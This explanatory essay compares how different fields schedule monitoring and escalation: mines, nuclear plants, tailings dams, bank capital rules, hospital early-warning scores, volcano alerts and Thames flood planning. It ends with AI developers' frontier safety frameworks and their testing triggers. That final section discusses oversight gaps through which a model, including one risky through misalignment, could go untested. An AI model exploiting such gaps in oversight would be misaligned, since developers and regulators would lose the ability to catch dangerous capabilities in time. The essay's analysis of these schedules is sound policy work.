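The forecast tends to be late because inverse velocity reaches zero only at infinite speed, and real slopes collapse before then. Cabrejo-Liévano (2013), in *Analysis of failures in open pit mines and consideration of the uncertainty*, studied radar records of 74 collapses. Half of the high walls, the steeper of the two wall types he studied, collapsed before their 24-hour average velocity exceeded about 130 mm a day. The slope in the example would reach that speed 18 hours before day 10.

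Averaging velocity over a shorter period gives a more accurate forecast close to the collapse, but the readings are noisier. Shellam and Coggan tested different averaging periods on one African mine collapse. Two hours before the collapse, velocities averaged over one hour predicted its time to within 20 minutes. Four hours before, the forecasts were far too early or far too late, depending on the averaging period.

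Cabrejo-Liévano recommends clearing high walls 8.5 hours before the predicted collapse when the forecast uses one-hour velocities, and more than 21 hours before when it uses 24-hour velocities. Even with these margins, about 5% of collapses would happen before the walls were cleared. He made the forecasts after the event and only for slopes that did collapse, so the results don't show how often the method would cause an unnecessary evacuation.

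Staff at Bingham Canyon originally planned to clear the pit when the method predicted that the Jordan Slide would collapse within 24 hours. Everyone was out when it collapsed in October 2019, but the forecasts had consistently been too late, and two hours before the collapse the slope had started moving too fast for the radar. The staff therefore changed the trigger to 36 hours.

Larger slope failures usually give more warning. Rose and Hungr, in *Forecasting Potential Slope Failure in Open Pit Mines*, report forecasts of three large collapses between two weeks and three months ahead. Lei and Sornette (2026), in *Universal scaling between precursory duration and event size across mechanically driven geohazards*, measured how long the acceleration lasted before 109 landslides, rockbursts, glacier breakoffs and volcanic eruptions. It lasted two and a half days before a 50 m³ roof collapse in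 an Australian coal mine and 109 days before a 54,000 m³ landslide at Veslemannen in Norway. Excluding volcanoes, the warning was about 2.2 times as long for each tenfold increase in volume. Individual cases varied too much to predict the date of a collapse from its size, but the pattern matters for choosing a survey interval, because a monthly survey could catch the build-up to a very large landslide but would probably miss the build-up to a small one.

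### Bingham Canyon in 2013

The plans in the table came after a much larger collapse at the same mine. The mine's instruments detected movement in the north-eastern wall in early 2013, and the company closed and removed a visitor centre on the unstable ground. Kosich (2013), in *Inside Bingham Canyon, N. American mining's largest, most successful landslide*, reports that the slope was moving at 2 inches (51 mm) a day by 10 April, when the mine evacuated the area. The mine also warned the public that a collapse was imminent.

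The wall collapsed about seven hours later and a second slide followed an hour and a half after that, but nobody was hurt. According to Pankow, Moore and colleagues (2014), in *Massive landslide at Utah copper mine generates wealth of geophysical data*, the collapse produced about 65 million cubic metres of debris and was probably the largest non-volcanic landslide in modern North American history.

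The mine's staff were much less successful at predicting how far the debris would travel. The mine lost 14 haul trucks and three shovels that they had left in places they thought were safe, and early estimates put the total cost at close to a billion dollars. *The 2013 Bingham Canyon mine failure* (Petley, 2017) summarises an account by Brad Ross, who worked on the mine's recovery. The engineers had expected the slope to fail like the smaller ones they knew, but it moved as two interacting blocks and went much faster and further. Ross thinks outside experts might have questioned that assumption, though he also suspects that nobody could have foreseen such an extreme event. His suspicion seems too generous, because Pankow and colleagues found that the debris travelled about as far as expected for a landslide of that size, so the main mistake was probably misjudging the kind and size of the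 collapse.

Earlier data might have helped with that. In 2010, a university study found satellite evidence of movement at the top of the slope, and the mine responded by inspecting the area and installing more survey markers. Williams, Ross and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of historic InSAR monitoring data prior to the Manefay Slide*, reprocessed the satellite images with newer methods and found that by 2009 the moving area already had roughly the outline of the eventual collapse. But movement then slowed for a year, so even a perfect map in 2009 would not have shown that the slope was going to fall.

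### Davis-Besse and the deferred inspection

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and corroded through more than six inches (15 cm) of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about 1 cm thick was holding back water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure.

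The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had asked the plants most at risk of such cracks to inspect their nozzles by the end of 2001. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then accepted a compromise shutdown date of 16 February. The NRC's Inspector General later concluded that staff had made this decision largely to limit the company's costs, and had in effect demanded proof of danger before acting.

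The delay was risky, but it did not cause most of the damage. FirstEnergy later estimated that the corrosion advanced about 5 cm a year, or well under 1 cm during the seven-week delay. The hole had been growing for years because earlier inspections were incomplete. Staff had seen boric acid deposits on the lid during several refuelling shutdowns, but they did not remove all of them or examine the metal underneath. The company had also repeatedly postponed a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect.

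The leakage also stayed below the plant's numerical trigger, which required operators to act if unexplained leaks exceeded one gallon a minute. That limit made sense for detecting a pipe about to break, but a much smaller leak of acid was enough to dissolve the lid. Other signs of trouble included air filters that clogged with rust every day or two instead of lasting for weeks. An NRC task force concluded that the company, the industry and the NRC itself had all failed to follow up what they knew.

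The Bingham Canyon mine treats losing sight of a slope as a reason to clear the area below it, whereas the Davis-Besse nuclear plant kept running even though its staff could not see parts of the reactor lid.

### Brumadinho and the dispute over warning signs

On 25 January 2019, a mining waste dam near Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed within seconds. The collapse released almost 10 million cubic metres of mud and killed 270 people, many of them in the mine's offices and canteen below.

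The owner, Vale, monitored the dam with ground radar, survey markers and water-pressure gauges. In December 2019, an expert panel appointed by Vale's lawyers reported that none of these instruments had detected significant changes before the collapse. It found that the dam had failed by *static liquefaction*, in which loose, wet material suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. Satellite data showed parts of the dam moving by up to 36 mm a year, which the panel considered normal settling.

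Grebby and colleagues (2021) disagreed after reanalysing satellite images with a method that picks up movement over more of the surface. They found movement that settling could not explain and that had accelerated in the two months before the collapse. Using inverse velocity, they concluded that the collapse had been foreseeable about 40 days in advance.

The satellite analysis shows that the instruments on site may have missed something, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could have issued a useful warning. The researchers knew which dam had collapsed and when, and the satellite passed over only every 12 days, so the last 40 days of their data contained three or four images. Slopes also often move faster in the wet season and then slow down again. In the years before the collapse at Veslemannen, the authorities raised the hazard level to red 16 times and cleared the area below each time.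 To find out how useful the satellite method is, researchers would have to apply it to many similar dams that are still standing and count the false alarms.

The cause of the collapse is also in dispute. The panel blamed slow internal deformation combined with heavy rain, but a 2021 study for Brazilian prosecutors blamed a drill that was boring into the dam that day. If the drill was responsible, the dam might have stood longer without it, and a forecast that gave the right date was partly lucky.

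The case is stronger that people could have known the dam was dangerous without knowing when it would fail. In 2018, the inspection company TÜV SÜD calculated a safety factor of 1.09 against liquefaction, meaning the dam's strength exceeded the load on it by only 9%. Experts had recommended at least 1.3 to Vale, but TÜV SÜD still certified the dam as stable. Brazil's mining agency later said that Vale had also failed to report problems during drainage work that year, and that the agency could have taken precautions had it known. A rule based on the safety margin would have required Vale to relocate the offices and canteen even if the dam had not moved.

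### Silicon Valley Bank and healthy capital ratios

After hundreds of US savings banks failed in the 1980s, Congress decided that regulators had too much freedom to wait. Since 1991, a system called *prompt corrective action* has tied their response to a bank's capital, the cushion of its owners' money that absorbs losses. In simplified form, the tiers are:

| Tier | Total capital (share of risk-weighted assets) | Leverage ratio (core capital as a share of all assets) | Main consequence |
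|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 10% | At least 5% | None |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% | At least 4% | Limits on some deposits |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 4% | Plan to restore capital, normally within 45 days |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 3% | Forced recapitalisation, sale or similar measures |
| Critically undercapitalised | Separate test: tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | Same test | Usually closure within 90 days |

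At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had a total capital ratio of about 16% and a leverage ratio of about 8%, comfortably in the top tier. But it had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, whose market value fell when interest rates rose. Banks could record bonds they intended to hold to maturity at close to their purchase price. The accounts of the bank's parent group therefore left out about $15 billion of losses, almost as much as the group's $16 billion of equity. At market prices, the group's equity would have been roughly 0.5% of its assets, far below the 2% line.

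About 94% of the bank's deposits were above the deposit insurance limit, so most of its customers' money was at risk if it failed. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on bond sales and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for another $100 billion when regulators closed the bank on 10 March. A schedule with deadlines of 45 and 90 days could not have worked, because the bank went from the top tier to closure in two days.

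Supervisors knew about some of the problems. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the number at similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review, published that April. But no rule specified how supervisors should respond, and they were slow to act. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had recommended in 2011 that regulators consider adding triggers based on something other than capital.

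Silicon Valley Bank was in danger because it combined large losses with depositors who could leave at once, so a trigger would have had to take account of both. Adding only a market-value test would not have been enough, since US banks together had over $600 billion of unrealised losses on securities at the end of 2022 and very few of them failed.

### How the same parts keep breaking

Operators are most tempted to postpone a check when it is expensive. Inspecting the Davis-Besse reactor lid meant shutting down a power plant, so the company had a strong reason to wait, and no reading forced it to stop operating. A schedule can reduce that temptation by treating a missed or incomplete check as a reason to escalate. Bridge rules take the weaker approach of capping the delay at three months.

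Fixed duties to act protect against people who would rather wait, but only if the rule uses the right quantity. Prompt corrective action left regulators little discretion, yet it was useless at Silicon Valley Bank because capital ratios did not reflect the danger. Engineers also need some freedom to respond to signs that the plan doesn't cover. A sensible rule lets them escalate freely but requires evidence before they stay in a lower tier, as the landfill rules do. Even a good plan can fail if staff don't follow it. Orica, a mining supplier, describes fatal slope collapses at several mines where radar had identified the unstable area, and blames poor use of response plans, among other problems.

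Liquefaction and bank runs are harder to manage because their final stage happens too fast to catch with checks at any practical interval. More frequent readings would not have given people at Brumadinho time to leave. For such risks, monitoring has to track the system's vulnerability, such as a dam's safety margin or a bank's share of uninsured deposits, and the protective measure has to be in place before the failure begins.

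These causes come from a few famous disasters, which are an unrepresentative sample. Investigators look for mistakes after a disaster and usually find some, but they rarely check how common the same mistakes are where nothing went wrong. If half of all plants had postponed an inspection, about half of the failed plants would have postponed one too, even if postponement were harmless. Schedules that work also attract little attention, since a bridge repaired on time prompts no investigation. The cases above show that particular parts of a schedule can fail, and sometimes how, but not how often.

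Estimating how well a schedule works would require records of all the sites under it, including those with no accident, and such records are rare. *Triggering Action Response Plan (TARP) and Risk Reduction*, a paper on mining-waste dams, notes that operators often adopt response plans without systematically evaluating whether the plans reduce risk.

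## How other fields tier risks that no single number captures

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had no rule that combined the bank's losses with the risk of a run. Hospitals, volcano observatories and flood planners also have to turn several measurements into a tier or a decision. Hospital staff add up points, volcanologists use their judgement, and the planners of London's flood defences tie each measurement to the decisions it affects.

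### Any-of rules and averages

The simplest rule is to escalate if any indicator passes its own limit. With ten independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm at every check, the chance of at least one false alarm per check is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The average time between false alarms falls from 20 checks with one indicator to two and a half with ten.

Planners can tighten the limits until each indicator gives a false alarm only 0.5% of the time, which brings the overall rate back to 5%. They can also require several alarms at once before they act. With the original limits, two or more of the ten indicators would give false alarms together 9% of the time, and three or more 1%. Either remedy makes it easier to miss a danger that shows up in only one indicator. The second also depends on the indicators being independent. If one faulty sensor feeds three of them, all three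 can give the same false alarm, which can look like confirmation.

Averaging has a different weakness. If one indicator rises by four SDs, which chance alone would produce about once in 30,000 readings, and the other nine stay where they were, the average rises by only 0.4. The table compares the two rules when errors are normal and both rules have a 5% false-alarm rate overall:

| True change | Chance that any one of the ten passes its limit | Chance that the average passes its limit |
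|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| One indicator rises by 4 SDs | 93% | 35% |
| All ten rise by 1 SD | 45% | 94% |

The average works better when every measure gets slightly worse, because random errors partly cancel, while the any-of rule works better when the danger is concentrated in one measure. Planners who don't know which pattern to expect can use both rules, but this produces more false alarms.

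### NEWS2, a summed score

British hospitals use both rules to detect patients who are getting worse. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) is the current version of a score that the college launched in 2012. Hospitals already had many such scores, and the college wanted staff who moved between wards or hospitals to find the same one everywhere.

Nurses take six measurements and record whether the patient is receiving extra oxygen. Readings in the normal range score 0, and those further away score up to 3. Extra oxygen adds 2 points, and new confusion or reduced consciousness adds 3, so the maximum is 20. The following patient is invented, but the scoring follows the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017):

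| Measurement | Range that scores 0 | Patient's reading | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12 to 20 | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | None | None | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 111 to 219 mmHg | 108 mmHg | 1 |
| Pulse per minute | 51 to 90 | 104 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 36.1 to 38.0 °C | 38.4 °C | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **6** |

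None of these readings is alarming by itself, but a patient with a total of 6 needs an urgent assessment. If the patient has an infection, a total of 5 or more also suggests a risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Suppose a nurse now gives her oxygen and her saturation rises to 97%. She loses the point for low saturation but gains two for needing oxygen, so her total goes up to 7. Without those two points, treatment would make her look healthier than she is.

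The total determines how often nurses repeat the measurements and who comes to see the patient. The tiers are in the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) and, for the highest scores, the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017):

| Score | Minimum frequency | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Routine monitoring |
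| 1 to 4 | Every 4 to 6 hours | A nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 3 for any one measurement | Every hour | The patient's own medical team reviews the case |
| 5 or 6 | Every hour | Urgent assessment by a clinician trained in acute illness |
| 7 or more | Continuous | Urgent or emergency assessment by a team with critical-care skills |

None of these thresholds depends on how fast a score rises. A patient whose score goes from 0 to 4 in a few hours is in the same tier as one who has scored 4 all week, although a nurse who notices the change can still escalate.

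Using a summed score also means assuming that a reading means the same thing in every patient. Some people with chronic lung disease normally have an oxygen saturation of about 90%, which scores 3 on the standard scale and would keep them on unnecessary hourly checks. The 2017 version therefore has a second saturation scale for them, on which 88 to 92% scores 0.

### How accurate the score is, and what it costs

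Smith and colleagues (2013) tested how well the original NEWS predicted death, cardiac arrest or unplanned admission to intensive care within 24 hours, using 198,755 sets of observations from one English hospital. A randomly chosen set of observations that preceded such an event had a higher score than a randomly chosen set that did not about 87% of the time. The figure was 89% for deaths but only 72% for cardiac arrests, some of which come without much warning. The test somewhat favoured NEWS, because researchers had used the same records to develop the score on which NEWS was based.

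Even an accurate score produces mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose that one set of observations in 200 precedes a serious event, and that a threshold catches 70% of those sets but also flags 10% of the others. About one alarm in 30 would precede an event. Hospitals can accept that if an alarm leads to a doctor's visit, but not if it leads to a transfer to intensive care.

The rule for single extreme values seems to add a lot of work while detecting few extra events. Jarvis and colleagues (2015) estimated that calling a doctor for every score of 3 on one measurement, as well as for every total of 5 or more, would increase doctors' workload by 40% but raise the number of serious events detected by only 3%, from 2.99 to 3.08 a day. The odds of a serious event were about a quarter as high for patients whose total of 3 came from one measurement as for patients with a total of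 5.

The Royal College of Physicians' *Outline clinical response to NEWS triggers* (2012) set the same response for a score of 3 on any one measure as for a total score of 5. The 2017 version gives the single 3 a separate, milder response but still requires hourly checks. The college could defend keeping the rule, since the evidence concerns the average patient and the rule is meant for unusual ones, such as someone who is suddenly confused but otherwise normal.

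Workload also affects whether the checks happen. NICE asks hospitals to check every adult patient at least every 12 hours, and more often if a reading is abnormal. Hands and colleagues (2013) found that nurses at one hospital often repeated observations late, even for patients with high scores, and took fewer at night. A schedule that puts too many patients on hourly checks can therefore delay checks on the patients who need them most.

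The benefits of NEWS2 to patients are less certain than its accuracy, because a score can predict accurately without saving lives. The best-known randomised test of emergency response, the MERIT trial (2005), introduced emergency teams at 12 of 23 Australian hospitals, with calls triggered by single measurements instead of a total score. It found no significant reduction in deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned intensive care admissions combined. That result may reflect slow or missing calls for help more than the choice of triggers.

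### Volcano alert levels and expert judgement

Volcanologists watch for earthquakes, swelling ground and changes in gas, any of which can mean that magma is rising. The same signals can precede an eruption at one volcano but not at another, so at most observatories scientists weigh the evidence and choose an alert level instead of calculating one with a formula. The levels are usually numbers or colours. The lowest means normal activity and the highest means that an eruption is imminent or under way. Authorities use the levels when they decide whether to close an area or evacuate people.

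Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises*, compared alert levels with what happened in 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. They looked at the 30 days before each eruption and sorted the alerts as follows:

| Alert level | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not raised before or during the eruption | 75 | 39% |
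| Raised only after the eruption began | 76 | 39% |
| Raised, then lowered before the eruption | 5 | 3% |
| Raised before the eruption, but not to a high level | 28 | 14% |
| Raised in steps to a suitably high level | 10 | 5% |

Scientists had therefore raised the alert level, and kept it raised, before only about a fifth of the eruptions. Even then, in most cases the level was still fairly low when the eruption began.

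About four in five of the misses were small eruptions, with a score of 2 or less on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, a scale of eruption size. The smallest of these include bursts of steam that give almost no warning. About 30% of eruptions of size 3 or more had a raised alert. Eruptions were also harder to forecast at volcanoes with an open vent, where magma can reach the surface without breaking rock. Scientists missed 43% of those eruptions entirely, compared with 22% at volcanoes with closed vents.

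Better instruments helped scientists raise the alert before eruptions. They did so before 14% of eruptions at volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby, and before 43% at volcanoes with three or four seismometers and other equipment. Practice seemed to matter less, because alerts were not consistently better at the volcanoes that erupted most often.

Some of the failures probably happened because observatories were reluctant to raise alerts. Winson and colleagues suspect that they feared alarming the public or driving away tourists. But some apparent misses were deliberate. When Sinabung in Indonesia sent ash 7 to 10 km into the air in 2013, officials kept the alert below the highest level because few people on the ground were at risk. They waited to raise it until a lava dome was likely to collapse, which would justify an evacuation. A study that compares alert levels only with eruption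 dates counts such restraint as an error.

About a third of all alerts ended without an eruption. Most of these were probably not false alarms in the strict sense, because magma can rise and then stop. They made up 42% of alerts at closed-vent volcanoes, where magma may have to rise several times before it breaks through, and 28% at open-vent ones. The share was highest, at 72%, at volcanoes with no instruments on site. If all the alerts without an eruption count as justified, 55% of alerts matched the state of the volcano. Nobody can calculate the share of unrest that scientists overlooked, because the data omit unrest that led to neither an alert nor an eruption.

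Winson and colleagues argue that observatories should raise alerts more readily, since late or missing alerts far outnumbered premature ones. That comparison understates the downside of early alerts, because it counts as premature only the five that scientists lowered before an eruption and omits the much larger number that no eruption followed. They also propose that scientists estimate the probability of an eruption and officials decide in advance what probability justifies action, which avoids this problem. If an evacuation costs a twentieth as much as the losses it would prevent, it is worth ordering at a probability of 5%. At that threshold, 19 out of 20 evacuations would be unnecessary, so a high rate of alerts without eruptions can reflect sound judgement.

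The record improved after 2003, possibly because of better instruments or a greater willingness to issue alerts. Nobody tested a points system on the same eruptions, so it is unknown whether one would have done better than the scientists.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, closes to keep storm tides out of the city. The barrier and 330 km of walls and embankments protect 1.42 million people from flooding, but the sea is rising. In 2012 the Environment Agency, the public body in charge of flood defence, and its partners published a plan for adapting these defences to 2100 and beyond.

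The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reports on ten indicators, which feed into different decisions:

- Sea level, extreme water levels and river flows go into the flood models, which determine how high the defences must be and by when.
- The condition of the defences and the operation of the barrier show how well the agency is maintaining the system.
- Changes in population, property and infrastructure can lead the agency to change the level of protection it plans for an area.
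- Erosion and the build-up of sediment affect the programme of upgrades, and the area of habitat affects plans for replacing what the sea will cover.
- The last two indicators, the social and commercial value of the riverside and public attitudes to flooding, help the agency assess the plan's wider benefits and its work with partners.

The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to *Taking an adaptive approach*. It does not combine the indicators into one score, so growth in the salt marshes (6% by 2021) cannot offset a rising sea, as it could in an average. A change in one indicator leads to a review of only the decisions that depend on it, rather than the whole plan.

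Major works take so long that the agency has to decide on them decades before the defences become inadequate. It forecasts when a threshold will be reached and subtracts the lead time:

decision date = forecast date of reaching the threshold − lead time

*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, an early account of the plan, marks these decision points and lead times on a timeline. The German development agency GIZ (2024) puts the lead time for a major change to the defences at 20 to 30 years. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the present barrier will probably stop providing the required protection in 2070, and the deadline for choosing what comes next is 2040. The seven options include upgrading the barrier and building a new one further downstream.

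The agency could instead wait until the sea reached a fixed alert level, but the right level would depend on how fast the sea rises afterwards. Between 1990 and 2018 it rose by 3.6 mm a year, which would add 11 cm over a 30-year lead time. Under the high scenario that the agency now uses, the sea rises by 1.15 m between 1990 and 2100, an average of 10.5 mm a year, which would add 31 cm over the same lead time. The agency therefore keeps the required heights of the defences fixed and moves the deadlines whenever the forecast changes.

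Waiting for a clear upward trend in the number of barrier closures would be risky, because by the time one is obvious there may be too little time left to build anything. The limit is an average of 50 closures a year, because each closure leaves less time for maintenance and makes the gates less reliable. Up to 2021, only three years had more than ten closures, but one of them, 2013–14, had 50. This variation comes from weather and tidal cycles, and the agency found no statistically significant increase.

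The number of closures also depends on the agency's choices. The agency sometimes closes the barrier to reduce river flooding in west London but plans to stop doing so by 2035, which will lower the count even if the sea keeps rising.

### What the reviews changed

The last full update took effect in 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists these changes:

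| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | By 2040 | By 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Choose the barrier's upgrade or replacement | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Have it in operation | By 2070 | By 2070 |

The monitoring review had suggested that the upstream work might be needed sooner, because the agency had adopted a higher sea-level projection and a higher starting point for ordinary high tides. Higher walls upstream let the barrier stay open for more of those tides. The agency still expected to need the new defences in 2070, but it brought the decision on the barrier forward because it had concluded that planning and approval would take longer than it first allowed. In effect, it raised the lead time from 20 years to 30. It also raised the planning time for the downstream walls from five years to between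 10 and 15.

The Environment Agency's main page for its plan, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), added a 15-year monitoring review in August 2026. That month, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that senior agency officials had told ministers the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The gates were closing more often than expected and could be closing 50 times a year by 2035. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build and would cost at least £20 billion.

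The official deadlines are still 2040 and 2070. But if the officials are right and the work takes 30 years, the decision is due between 2020 and 2030, and the early part of that range has already passed. If the work takes 20 years, the decision is due between 2030 and 2040. Doing some of the preparation before the decision can gain time, and the agency plans to secure land for a new barrier by 2050. To keep all the options open until it chooses one, it needs rights to the land for each.

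The plan's main test will be a decision on the barrier, and none has yet been made under it. There is also little evidence from elsewhere. Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2018) quote an earlier assessment that very little work has evaluated how planners use this approach and whether it helps them.

### Choosing a method and calibrating the tiers

A summed score suits a hospital because nurses assess thousands of similar patients and need an answer within minutes. It works best when several moderate problems together are about as serious as one severe one, and when the organisation can handle many false alarms. An override for extreme values covers cases where one measurement matters much more than the rest, but the NEWS results show that planners should check how much extra work it creates.

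Expert judgement is more useful when there are few comparable cases and the meaning of one signal depends on the others. Experts can take account of a volcano's history or a broken sensor, which a fixed score cannot. But the volcano record suggests that they often delay. An organisation that relies on experts can agree in advance on the probability that justifies action, so that they don't have to decide this during a crisis.

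Separate indicators tied to decisions make sense when protection takes years to build and different measurements are relevant to different parts of it. They work poorly in emergencies because someone must first work out what each change implies. They also depend on a forecast, which can be no more accurate than its estimates of growth and lead time.

With any of these methods, planners need to find out how much risk each tier represents. Hospitals can compare scores with deaths over the next 24 hours and adjust the thresholds. The Environment Agency has to set its thresholds before London floods. It knows that water will come over a wall that is lower than the tide, but it has to use a record much shorter than 1,000 years to estimate the height of a tide with a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year. Volcanologists have some evidence of both kinds, because they partly understand how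 magma rises and have records of a few past eruptions at each volcano. They can supplement these with records from similar volcanoes.

Planners who have neither recorded outcomes nor a good understanding of the process behind a risk can still add up points or ask experts to choose a tier. But they cannot tell whether a total of 7 is dangerous, or whether the next tier should start at 5 or 9. Composite indices of AI capability have the same problem.

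## The schedules AI developers and regulators have written

Developers of the most capable AI models have had to write monitoring schedules without records of past outcomes to calibrate them against. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. These documents, called frontier safety frameworks, name dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them and describe what the company will do when a model reaches a threshold. The European Union has since published a code with similar parts.

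The documents are evidence of how the companies designed their schedules, but they aren't evidence that the schedules work, just as a mine's response plan isn't evidence that staff will clear the pit in time.

### Effective compute as a clock

Capability can grow a lot in one training run and hardly at all in the following months, so the early frameworks measured the interval between tests partly by growth in *effective compute* instead of time. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and effective compute also accounts for better training methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines a K-fold increase as the improvement in performance that K times the training compute would have given the older model. A developer that doubles its compute and finds a method twice as efficient therefore increases effective compute fourfold.

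The three developers chose different triggers. The last column gives the time each would take if effective compute grew ninefold a year, a rate that Anthropic uses as an illustration in a later version of its policy:

| Framework | Growth in effective compute that triggers tests | Time limit | Time to reach the growth trigger at 9× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4× | 3 months | 7.6 months |
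| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2× | None | 3.8 months |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 (an aim) | 6× | 3 months of fine-tuning | 9.8 months |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4× | 6 months | 7.6 months |

Anthropic set the time limits because effective compute doesn't capture all of the growth in a model's capabilities. After the main training run, developers improve a model through fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), better prompts and software tools. Anthropic had no way to convert those gains into effective compute, so it counted calendar months instead.

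If effective compute grows ninefold a year, Anthropic's six-month limit would come before its growth trigger. The trigger would come first only if effective compute grew more than 16-fold a year or one training run made a large jump, which makes it a useful safeguard against acceleration. At 81-fold growth a year, the trigger would require tests after 3.8 months without anyone rewriting the schedule, while a developer that tested only every six months would let effective compute grow ninefold between tests.

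The 2023 policy also had a numerical safety buffer. Anthropic meant its tests to trigger a warning while a model's effective compute was still one-sixth of the dangerous level. A model that just missed triggering the warning could grow fourfold in effective compute before the next test, which left a factor of 1.5 for measurement error and lead time. At ninefold growth a year, effective compute would increase by that factor in a little over two months.

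Anthropic could not show that it had this buffer. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reports that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and that it could not confidently predict such margins with its methods. It relied on rough predictions instead. Some tests also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

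The same review found that one round of tests finished three days after its three-month deadline. In response, Anthropic doubled the limit to six months. It argued that the shorter interval had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing, and that the three extra days had improved elicitation. The concern is reasonable, but a three-day overrun is weak evidence for adding three months, and Anthropic could also have hired more testers.

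### How Anthropic's 2025 schedule worked

Version 2.2 of the policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, came closest to the schedules in other fields. In the first of its two stages, Anthropic checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had tested thoroughly, meaning that effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of improvements had accumulated. If neither condition applied, Anthropic did not have to test the model further, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could still order more testing.

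A model that met either condition went through a comprehensive assessment, ideally within about a month. Staff had to do four things:

- map the ways in which someone could misuse the model, or in which it could cause harm by itself;
- run tests that gave strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills;
- show that a realistic attacker could not get much more out of it, using versions without the usual safety training;
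- forecast informally how much results would improve before the next round.

The forecast served as an alert threshold. A model could stay in its tier only if staff could make the case that it was unlikely to reach the action threshold before the next tests. Otherwise, Anthropic had to act as though the model had already crossed it. This put the burden of proof on the company, as the landfill rules put it on the operator.

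If a model was just below a threshold, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready, in effect shortening the interval between tests. Once a model needed stronger security, the company could not train another of equal or greater capability until that security was in place. It planned to enforce this by tracking effective compute during training, so that it could test a new model before it was finished.

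The weakest part was the measurement of effective compute. Anthropic called effective compute a fairly new concept and an open research question, and planned to estimate it from performance on a weighted mix of data on subjects such as coding and science. If a model improved faster at a dangerous task than on that mix, the two-stage design could skip a full test that the model needed.

### Reports instead of test dates

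In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped both triggers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, instead schedules a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the models' capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. It reflects the situation on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. It covers all publicly available models, as well as internal models that pose significantly more risk than earlier ones through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend) or automated research.

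The policy also calls for analyses of single models outside the regular schedule. One is due when Anthropic publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. Another is due within 30 days after Anthropic finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research.

The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, not when staff start using the model. If nobody reaches it, a model that goes into internal use just after one report's coverage date could wait about seven months for the next report. The policy does not specify how often staff must test internal models to see whether the 30-day rule applies. Outside review takes longer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's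 Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. The review covered models from 15 July, which METR thought had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic gives two main reasons for the change. The first, a technical one, is that it cannot specify far in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. Fixed tests may miss new dangers or signal danger too early, and Anthropic's best tests change often. The policy therefore describes thresholds in words and calls for a strong argument that risk is low, based on any kind of evidence.

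The second reason is competition. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised to keep its own models' risks acceptable whatever its rivals did. It now argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones could set the pace. The new policy therefore separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company promises to delay development only when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when they all have strong safeguards that it has not matched. In other cases, it says it would strongly consider a pause.

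Competition is relevant to whether a company should stop at a threshold, but it isn't a reason to test less predictably. A company that declines to pause alone could still commit to testing every model at fixed points.

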